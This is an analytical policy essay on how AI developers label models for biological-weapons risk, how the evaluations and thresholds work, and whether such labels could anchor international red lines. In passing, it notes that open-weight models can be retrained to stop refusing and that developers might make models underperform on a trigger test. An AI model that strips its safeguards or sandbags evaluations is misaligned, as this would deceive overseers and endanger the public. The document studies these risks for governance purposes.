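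The list covers policies, not test results. It shows that Amazon had a policy but not how its 2026 models scored, and Mistral and the Chinese developers may still have run tests. The biological-risk status of all their latest models is best treated as unconfirmed. A developer may also have a policy that isn't public. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas a California law requires large developers to publish theirs.

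### Thresholds without measurements

A company can have a policy that lacks a usable threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.

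Under the standard they applied, a developer should name a measurable sign of risk and a measurable strength of safeguard, and commit to having safeguards of that strength whenever a model shows that sign. If it can't, it should stop development or deployment until it can. xAI's rule of 1 in 20 set a strength for the safeguard but no level of capability at which the safeguard became necessary, so no test result could have produced a label.

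These scores depend on the assessors' judgment and measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more in practice than it promises in its policy. Still, the scores are relevant to the missing labels. If a threshold has no measurable condition, a developer that reports a model as above or below it gives outsiders its own judgment and very little information about the model. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let an industry lower its standards together.

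### Tests of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most useful comparison group because anyone can download and test them without the developer's help. In theory, an outsider can take over all three steps by setting the threshold, supplying the tests and publishing the result, even if the developer doesn't want it published.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese government-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 18 models, 13 of them open, from developers including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. The institute sorted the models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red zone in which development or release should stop. It placed no model in the red zone for any risk. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models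 were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before going further. It rated the models' hazardous biological knowledge one step higher on its scale than their ability to troubleshoot laboratory protocols.

The set did not include Claude Opus 4, the only model that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had labelled by then. So none of the tested models had a label, and an assessor that had made none of them still could not clear most of them. The result is old, and the developers have long since replaced those models, but it shows that in mid-2025 there was reasonable doubt about unlabelled models too.

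In a more recent comparison, Meta tested Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside Muse Spark 1.1. Meta competes with Moonshot AI, so it is not a neutral assessor, but it did not help make Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 41.6% | 44.6% | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Molecular biology | 45.1% | 46.2% | 56.0% | 53.2% |
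| Work with human pathogens | 53.8% | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Biological design with software tools (0–100) | 36.0 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 55.2 |

On the first two tests, Kimi K2.5 was within three points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap that could be due to chance. It was much further behind on the last test, in which a model uses specialised software for complex design tasks. Meta considers such work most relevant to more highly skilled users. If these results are typical, open models are closest to the frontier in the knowledge that matters for the lower thresholds, which concern novices, and furthest behind in the skills that matter for the higher ones.

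### Why downloadable models change the comparison

Filters, account reviews and bans work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic guards its models' weights against theft, but anyone can download an open model's weights, run the model without the filters, and retrain it so that it no longer refuses. The developer can't recall those copies if later tests show that the model is dangerous.

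Suppose a labelled closed model is 90% likely to be dangerous and its safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. Under the earlier cost rule, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18% of the harm that a dangerous model without safeguards would do. An unlabelled open model with no effective safeguards has the same expected loss if it is 18% likely to be dangerous. Above 18%, the open model is the greater risk, even though the closed model may be almost five times as likely to be dangerous. If the closed model's safeguards prevent only 40% of the harm, the break-even point rises to 54%.

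Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Once an attacker can get help from an open model, filters on a closed one prevent only the additional harm that its extra ability would allow. There may be little additional harm to prevent if the closed model is small and cheap. The filters would still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run an open model, and the lower thresholds concern the least capable attackers.

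### What a lag of some months implies

The usual reply is that the labelled models are still the ones to worry about, because open models trail the best closed ones by some months. The VCT gives a rough estimate of this lag. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly above the figure Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4.5, released under ASL-3 four months earlier. But the estimate is fragile, because Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 42%, which would mean there was no lag.

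Moonshot also has a newer model, Kimi K3, which scored 69% on one coding test in SpaceXAI's August card, compared with 67% for Grok 4.6 and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card has no biology scores for Kimi K3, and coding ability is a poor guide to virology ability, but it would be surprising if Kimi K3 were no better than Kimi K2.5 at virology.

A lag delays the crossing of a fixed threshold but doesn't prevent it:

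date an open model crosses = date the first closed model crosses + lag

OpenAI's High threshold, with its 2021 baseline, is fixed in this sense. If closed models crossed such a threshold in January 2026 and open models lag by six months, open models crossed it in July. Open models would always stay below a threshold that moved with the frontier, but only because it would measure their rank against closed models. The help a novice needs to make a known pathogen doesn't increase when a better model comes out.

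The lag still gives governments and vaccine makers time to prepare, and it lets researchers study a new ability while it is available only behind filters. Because open models follow closed ones, the doubts about the first labels also apply to them. Open models that match the closed models of mid-2025 have probably reached the level that Hong and colleagues tested in the laboratory, where the benefit to novices was modest at most. An unlabelled open model of early 2026 may therefore be no more dangerous than Opus 4 was, but it is just as hard to rule out serious risk.

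## Whether a higher threshold restores the distinction

If nearly every leading model has the lower label, outsiders could treat it as routine and look to the next threshold for information. Anthropic calls its next threshold CB-2, and OpenAI calls its own Critical. Anthropic has judged every Claude model so far to be below CB-2, so the first model it placed above that threshold would stand out. How much outsiders could learn from the higher label would depend on what the threshold covers, how Anthropic tests for it, and how much doubt Anthropic tolerates before applying the label.

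### What the second levels cover

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. With it, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of Covid-19, and the model's help is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

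Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a known or new threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI uses the same process to decide whether a model is Critical as it does for High. The biology scores it published for the GPT-5.6 models come from tests related to High, and a good score on them is a poor guide to how far a model is from Critical. OpenAI has applied Critical, its top label, to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity.

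Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, instead added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) below the existing Critical Capability Level (CCL). Both concern uplift to people with low to medium resources, compared with having no generative AI. The TCL covers a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", while the CCL covers additional expected harm at severe scale. Before releasing a model at the CCL, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model at the TCL, it requires only an assessment of the remaining risk.

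The TCL could help outsiders tell apart models that Google would once have reported only as below the CCL. But if models keep improving, reaching the TCL will become routine before reaching the CCL does, because the TCL is lower. Google also lists no biological level above the CCL, which concerns much the same kind of attacker as the other companies' lower thresholds. The top biological levels at Google and Anthropic are not equivalent, since Google's concerns help for people with modest resources and Anthropic's concerns replacing world-leading experts.

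### How the wording of CB-2 changed

According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company first added a level of this kind in March 2025, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By April 2026 the threshold also covered other groups. Anthropic rewrote it again in version 3.3 of the policy, on 26 May 2026. The table paraphrases the two versions that Anthropic printed side by side two days later, when it released Opus 4.8.

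| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Significant help | A working substitute for scarce expertise |
| Who gets it | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team |
| What they can do with it | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Complete the whole process, from design to deployment |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
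| Baseline | None in the definition | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent" behind the earlier threshold. It said its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. There was good reason to want a clearer definition, because almost any capable scientific tool gives an expert team some help, and the word "significantly" doesn't specify how much is too much. Comparing the model with a human specialist gives testers something more definite to look for.

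However, Anthropic's assurance implies only that a model below the old threshold, for the reasons Anthropic gave, is also below the new one. A model below the new threshold might still have crossed the old one, and whether it would have matters more for later models.

Mythos 5, the first model to advance Anthropic's frontier after the change, may be an example. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Most readers would call that significant help. Anthropic also wrote in its changelog that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, whereas it had described its April edits as mostly clarifications.

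The change in the scale of harm complicates the comparison. The old threshold required damage far beyond that of Covid-19, while the new one also includes damage on Covid-19's scale. A model that helped only with weapons at the lower end of the new range could have been below the old threshold because of scale alone. Anthropic doesn't report its findings on Mythos 5 separately for the two scales, so outsiders can't be sure whether the model would have met the old threshold.

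On balance, Anthropic's revised threshold requires a higher level of help from the model but a smaller amount of harm. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic made the change to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, and the company published both versions. But "below CB-2" has meant something different since 26 May, just as being below Google DeepMind's CCL meant something different for Gemini 3 Pro than it had for Deep Think.

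### Clearing models by comparison

Anthropic compares new models with earlier ones for both thresholds, but with opposite results. For CB-1, it gives a new model the label if the model is at least as capable as an earlier one that has it. For CB-2, it clears a new model if the model is no more capable than one it has already cleared. Both inferences are sound if Anthropic has ranked the models' capabilities correctly.

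| Model | Released | Decision on CB-2 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Below | Expert red-teaming, trials with people and automated tests |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Below | Automated tests and comparison with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Below, but "near the border" | Expert red-teaming, trials with people and automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Below, "with some uncertainty" | Red-teaming, a team exercise and automated tests |
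| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sep 2026 | Below | Comparison with Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Oct 2026 | Below | Automated tests and comparison with stronger models |

It isn't always obvious which of two models is more capable. In one test, models predict how well different RNA sequences will perform and then design better ones. Anthropic scores the predictions by how closely the model's ranking matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. Across all the sequences, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview at 0.768, although Anthropic regarded Opus 4.8 as the weaker model. Anthropic then added a measure that covered only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

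Anthropic argued that accuracy on the top-ranked sequences matters more because researchers would develop only the most promising ones. This is sensible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen the measure before seeing the results. Similarly, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, but Anthropic still placed it below them because it struggled to turn its predictions into designs and did poorly on longer, open-ended research tasks.

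A chain of comparisons also needs a well-tested model at the top. Mythos Preview was that model for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had cleared, so the company had to test it directly.

### Tests of the strongest models

Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped run the RNA test and had already given it to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set two marks for notable capability, the 75th percentile of their scores and the top score. Opus 4.8 missed the first mark for design, although it was above the 90th percentile for prediction. Mythos 5 passed the first mark for both design and prediction, and in one of its eight attempts it designed a better sequence than any of the 57 people had. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 also matched the top performers in the job market on this kind of task.

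Anthropic describes the test as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design new sequences. Like the written virology tests at the lower threshold, it can only help rule a model out. A second test made with Dyno, on a harmless virus used in gene therapy, has already become much less useful for telling models apart. By the time Anthropic tested Mythos 5, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards had beaten the reference score set by a specialised biology model.

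Anthropic therefore increasingly relies on exercises with people. Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

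Anthropic took the result to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But six teams provide only modest evidence for that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. If a specialist team were twice as likely as a generalist team to win any head-to-head comparison, generalists would still take both places about 8% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now be about 71% confident that the teams were equal. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

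Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, so the specialists' lead probably has more to do with who took part than with any loss of ability in the model.

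In expert red-teaming, specialists rate how much a model adds on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. Two biologists rated Mythos 5 at about specialist level or above. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, which means it saves experts meaningful time. Two chemists put Mythos 5.1 at specialist level, while a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated any of its models at 4.

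That is the most direct evidence that the models fall short of CB-2, since the threshold is about replacing world-leading specialists. But the line between ratings isn't sharp. Several people who tested Mythos 5 said it gave help that "few people could provide on demand", which is similar to the scale's description of a 4. They also said this help stayed within published knowledge.

Anthropic also asked five teams of three to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. In a separate trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet.

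### Ruling a model out by its weaknesses

Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and had poor strategic judgment, sometimes going ahead with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also gave less weight to short tests because, in its experience, AI does worse on real work than on well-defined tasks.

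These are reasonable grounds for the decision, because a specialist who can't tell a good plan from a bad one is not world-leading, however much they have read. But this is a less secure way to rule a model out than showing that it fails a basic task, because Anthropic has to be confident that the weakness is real, that users can't work around it and that it matters enough to stop the whole project.

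Some weaknesses have already changed within a few months. Testers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations, a problem Anthropic expected users could reduce with better prompts and tools. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found, which takes more expertise to catch. Anthropic added this error to its list of disqualifying weaknesses, along with poor technical calibration, such as giving estimates without warning that they were uncertain.

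Red-teaming may also have made Mythos 5.1 look weaker than it is, because testers generally used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version had the weaknesses to a greater degree than the final model, and said that this modestly reduced its confidence in the decision.

### Outside review and the risk of a sudden jump

The outside reviewers who criticised the lack of independent assessment of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that it probably doesn't reach CB-2. They were mainly concerned that the decision depended so much on a few people. They estimated that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. In a group of three, one unusual rating can greatly change the overall result, as the chemist who gave the model 0 shows.

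The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources in its tests. In the RNA test, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. That many tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. The reviewers estimated that a suitable human researcher would be paid $150 to $250 an hour, and that people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They recommended giving the model more computing power, or publishing how its score changes as computing power increases.

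Some of Anthropic's results support this criticism. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight earlier attempts to learn from, a 24-hour limit and twice as many tokens, it improved on every measure. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the extra computing contributed. But it suggests that the standard test underestimates what a patient user could get from the model.

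The reviewers found no new automated test for CB-2 after May 2026, and worried that evaluations that depend on experts' time will become impractical as models improve faster. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers to see its periodic risk reports with very few redactions and publish their findings. This could uncover a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2, but the review may come after a model is in use.

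In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. thezvi agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. This doubt applies most strongly to comparisons with earlier models. They work well while each model is slightly better or worse than the last, because Anthropic can see a threshold approaching. If a new model suddenly became good at forming original ideas, earlier models' scores would have given little warning.

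Anthropic could still notice the jump in the evaluations it runs on the finished model before release. But it has found that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise and repeated attempts, so a 16-hour exercise might miss an ability that skilled users discover over several months. Outsiders would then see "below CB-2" on a model that was above that threshold.

### Whether the higher label would spread in the same way

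None of Anthropic's models currently has the higher label, CB-2, so it carries as little information about the differences between them as a label they all have. If one model in 20 had the CB-2 label, it could carry at most 0.29 bits per model on average, but about three-quarters of that information would come from the one model that outsiders most need to notice.

For now, Anthropic's ranking of its models below the line is more informative. Anthropic places Haiku 5.5 above Sonnet 5 but below Opus 5 in the ability to develop new weapons. It places Sonnet 5.5 at or below Opus 5, and well below Opus 5.5. These estimates are rough, but they distinguish between models that have the same labels.

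Whether the CB-2 label would remain rare depends on how much evidence Anthropic requires. So far, it has used very different standards for its two thresholds. It wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", but it withheld the CB-2 label from the same model even though the model was near that threshold.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company estimates the probability that each of its five models has reached the higher threshold.

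| Model | Probability that it has reached the threshold | Label with a 1% cutoff | Label with a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | No | No |
| B | 2% | Yes | No |
| C | 10% | Yes | No |
| D | 40% | Yes | No |
| E | 70% | Yes | Yes |

With a precautionary cutoff of 1%, the company labels four models, which have on average a 31% chance of having reached the threshold. With a cutoff of 50%, it labels only model E, which has a 70% chance. A label is therefore more informative about the model that has it when the cutoff is higher. But model D then has no label despite a 40% chance of having reached the threshold, and the expected number of dangerous models left unlabelled is about 0.5.

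Anthropic has avoided part of this problem by separating the safeguards from the label. It added new biology classifiers to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, without placing the model at CB-2. It had done something similar before. In February 2026 it found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company that can take precautions without applying the label can reserve it for models that it believes have crossed the threshold.

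That arrangement also makes it easy never to apply the label. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and share policy recommendations with governments. The broader filters on Fable 5 already cover part of this. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security strong enough that well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

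Anthropic doesn't appear to meet that standard yet. It thought a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. If Anthropic gave such a model the CB-2 label, it would be announcing that it had fallen short of its own recommendation. A company in that position has a reason to withhold the label in close cases, even if its staff are trying to be fair. The pressure is weaker at CB-1, because Anthropic already has the safeguards and expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to others.

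Once Anthropic applied the higher label, it would probably spread much as the lower one did. The 2023 baseline is fixed, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give the same label to any later model that matched the first CB-2 model, and it would already have built the filters. For CB-1, 17 months passed between the first precautionary label on Opus 4 and the label on Haiku 5.5. If CB-2 spread at a similar pace, it would separate the strongest models from the rest for a year or two before becoming routine.

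## What a red line could be anchored to

A red line on AI is a limit that states or companies agree not to cross, with consequences for anyone who does. A government could tie a red line for biological risk to the labels that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use, though these are only some of the candidates. The companies designed these labels for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and a rule that suits that purpose may work badly as a ban.

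### What the proposals ask for

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes such thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. Under the Seoul wording, however, a company can sell a model with dangerous abilities and still keep the promise if its safeguards are good enough.

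The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They don't endorse any particular line, but one of their examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. They envisage a treaty, national regulators and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance.

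The organisers write that red lines on AI behaviour have already begun to take shape in the companies' own policies, although the definitions would need to be stricter and more consistent. They also argue for urgency by pointing out that the companies rate their newest models as posing medium to high biological risk. But OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence when it applied its High label in 2025, so the campaign is treating a precautionary label as if it were a measurement of risk.

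The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A biological red line would need both, and states have not yet agreed on either.

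Political support has grown nonetheless. In September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and the UN human rights chief called for red lines with independent verification. The United States is the main obstacle. Its representative at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him and describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two countries have so far found it easier to cooperate on incidents than on prohibitions.

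### Five anchors and eight models

The table applies five possible rules to the same eight models. Three depend on the developer's label: a ban on models with the lower label, a ban on models with the higher one, and a ban on releasing a labelled model without specified safeguards. The other two depend on a measurement. Because there is no agreed measurement, the table uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with cutoffs invented for illustration. One rule bans any model that scores above 50%, and the other bans any model that scores at least 5 points above every earlier score in the table.

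| Model | VCT score | Lower label | Higher label | Labelled but released without safeguards | Score above 50% | 5 points above earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | About 30% | No | No | No | No | Starting point |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 35% | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | Unconfirmed | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 41.6% | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Yes |
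| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | 57.4% | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 52.0% | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.6 (Aug 2026) | 67.4% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Oct 2026) | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Different testers produced the scores, so the last two columns are only rough.

A ban tied to the lower label would be the easiest to enforce, because the developer decides whether the label applies and its announcement would prove the breach. But the ban would wrongly prohibit Haiku 5.5, a small model with filters, and allow Grok 4.6, which has the highest score in the table.

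A red line at the label would ban products that have safeguards because of what the models could do without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, explains that capability thresholds mark abilities that may pose unacceptable risks "absent mitigation measures". The public, however, uses labelled models with the safeguards on. Anthropic and OpenAI sell these models lawfully, and their own policies require them to add protection to a labelled model, not withdraw it. A ban at that level would have removed all six Claude models that Anthropic listed from July to October 2026.

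The higher label has the opposite problem, because none of the eight models has it. The developer still decides whether the label applies, and its announcement is still the proof. A ban would add to Anthropic's existing reasons for withholding the CB-2 label. The companies' upper levels don't match either, and Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not yet turned its Critical threshold for biology into published tests. A model that greatly helped novices but not experts could stay below Anthropic's higher threshold indefinitely.

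A red line could prohibit releasing a labelled model without specified safeguards. The developer would still decide whether a model needed safeguards, but a regulator could check that they were in place by trying to get past the filters and examining the company's records. None of the eight models is known to have crossed such a line on public release. The nearest case is Anthropic's failure to run its bioweapon classifiers on its contractors' platforms. That would be a breach if contractor access counted as release, which a treaty could define, but either way a regulator would have had a specific failure to investigate.

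Under this rule, a developer who never applies a label never owes any safeguards. Governments could close that gap by requiring safeguards on every frontier model unless the developer shows an outside assessor that the model doesn't need them. But developers of open-weight models can't enforce filters, so they would have to prove their models safe or not release them. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with Clement Delangue, head of the open-source platform Hugging Face. He told the Security Council that wider use of open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

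A measured trigger takes the decision away from the developer. Outsiders set the test and its conditions, and the score alone determines whether a model crosses the line, so labelled and unlabelled models are treated the same. A cutoff of 50% would catch Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.6, and a cutoff of 22.1%, the expert average, would catch all six models with a score. The trigger would be objective, but neither cutoff corresponds to a known level of danger. Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on that particular test.

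The added-risk rule judges a model by the difference its release makes, which is the right test for a small model that offers nothing new. Applying it would require someone with access to every developer's results to compare the model with those already released. The table shows how erratic the results can be. Kimi K2.5 crosses the line at 41.6% but GPT-5.5 does not at 52.0%, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 16 days before GPT-5.5. If the table included Grok 4, whose score of 55% dates from July 2025, neither Kimi K2.5 nor Mythos Preview would cross the line. xAI published that score only months later, so at the time an assessor without access to xAI's results would have reached a different verdict.

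Small increases also accumulate. If each release may add just under 5 points, ten releases can add almost 50 without a breach. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the comparison at a certain date, but that would create another fixed threshold, which every good model would eventually cross.

The added-risk rule also has to say how people can get the earlier models. Anterola and colleagues handle this with a multiplier:

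expected harm under a form of release = exposure × expected harm with ordinary public access

Exposure is 1 for ordinary access, where the public uses a model through the company's servers. It is less than 1 if only vetted users have access, and possibly more than 1 if the weights are open. If it were 3 for open weights, an open model would be expected to do more harm than a closed model that is twice as harmful under ordinary access. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so it could have added more risk than its score suggests, even if stronger closed models were already on sale.

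### Capability and conduct

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a red line based on capability cannot separate them. Suppose the public uses one such model behind strict filters, a vetted vaccine laboratory uses it with looser ones, someone posts its weights online, and someone uses it to work on a weapon. A capability line would treat all four cases the same, while a line based on conduct can allow the first two and prohibit the others.

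Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a red line based on conduct to the Security Council in September 2026. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its member states from developing these weapons by any means, so the ban alone would add little to their duties. Verification would add more because the convention has no inspection body. The organisers of the *Global Call* note that the later Chemical Weapons Convention created one.

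The campaign's example, a ban on any system that "facilitates" weapons development, could mean a system that has helped somebody or one that could help if its filters failed. On the second reading, the ban would cover nearly every labelled model, including those that have never given a dangerous answer.

Lines on users' conduct often apply too late. A secret weapons programme leaves little evidence, and investigators may find it only after an attack. A line on developers' conduct, such as a ban on releasing a model without filters, can apply before anyone is harmed. It still depends on a finding about capability, because there is no point in requiring bioweapon filters on a model that knows no biology. But a mistake in that finding is much less serious than it would be under a capability ban. If the regulator wrongly includes a safe model, the developer has to add a filter but doesn't lose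 the product.

### What a ban would do to voluntary labels

The strongest practical objection to using the labels as red lines is that companies would stop applying them. The earlier cost rule can show why. In that example, a dangerous model does 125 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 80% of the harm. Suppose a ban prevents all the harm but costs the company 50 units in lost business. The company can also add safeguards without announcing a label, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro.

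| Probability that the model is dangerous | No label, no safeguards | Safeguards without a label | Label that triggers safeguards | Label that triggers a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 11 | 11 | 50 |
| 90% | 112.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 50 |

If the label triggers only safeguards, the company loses nothing by announcing it beyond what it loses by adding the safeguards, so a cautious company can label a model that is 97% likely to be safe. Once the label triggers a ban, the company does better in every row of the table by adding the safeguards and saying nothing. Even a company certain that its model was dangerous would expect to lose 26 units with unannounced safeguards and 50 with a label.

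This company counts all the harm to other people as its own loss, so it isn't behaving selfishly. With these numbers, the ban is worse than a guarded release. If the harm were four times as large, a ban would be better for the model that is 90% likely to be dangerous, because it would lose 50 units and a guarded release would lose 91. But a company that counted only half the harm would put its loss from a guarded release at 46 units, less than the 50 from a ban, and would still keep quiet. A label-based ban would therefore fail in some of the cases where a ban was justified.

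A ban triggered by labels would probably discourage other safety practices as well as labelling. A company's internal test results could become evidence against it, so it would have less reason to run difficult tests or record the results. If regulators began to treat strong biology filters as an admission that a model was dangerous, the company would have a reason to weaken them. The ban would also fall on the developers who had been most open, while competitors who had never applied a label kept selling similar models.

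No government has tied a ban to a label, so this is a prediction. California's law on frontier AI creates a milder version of the same incentive. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers that break their own safety frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law doesn't penalise a developer for missing a standard shared with other companies, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, but they don't show that fear of fines was the cause.

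### Ways to keep the warnings

Outside assessors could make the decision instead, so that a company can't avoid a ban by staying silent. They would need legal rights of access, because a developer could otherwise withhold the most worrying results. Even with access, they might find few independent records at many companies, since seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for involving internal auditors. Assessors would also be limited to the tests that exist. If the evidence is ambiguous, they would face the same choice as the company between banning on suspicion and waiting for proof.

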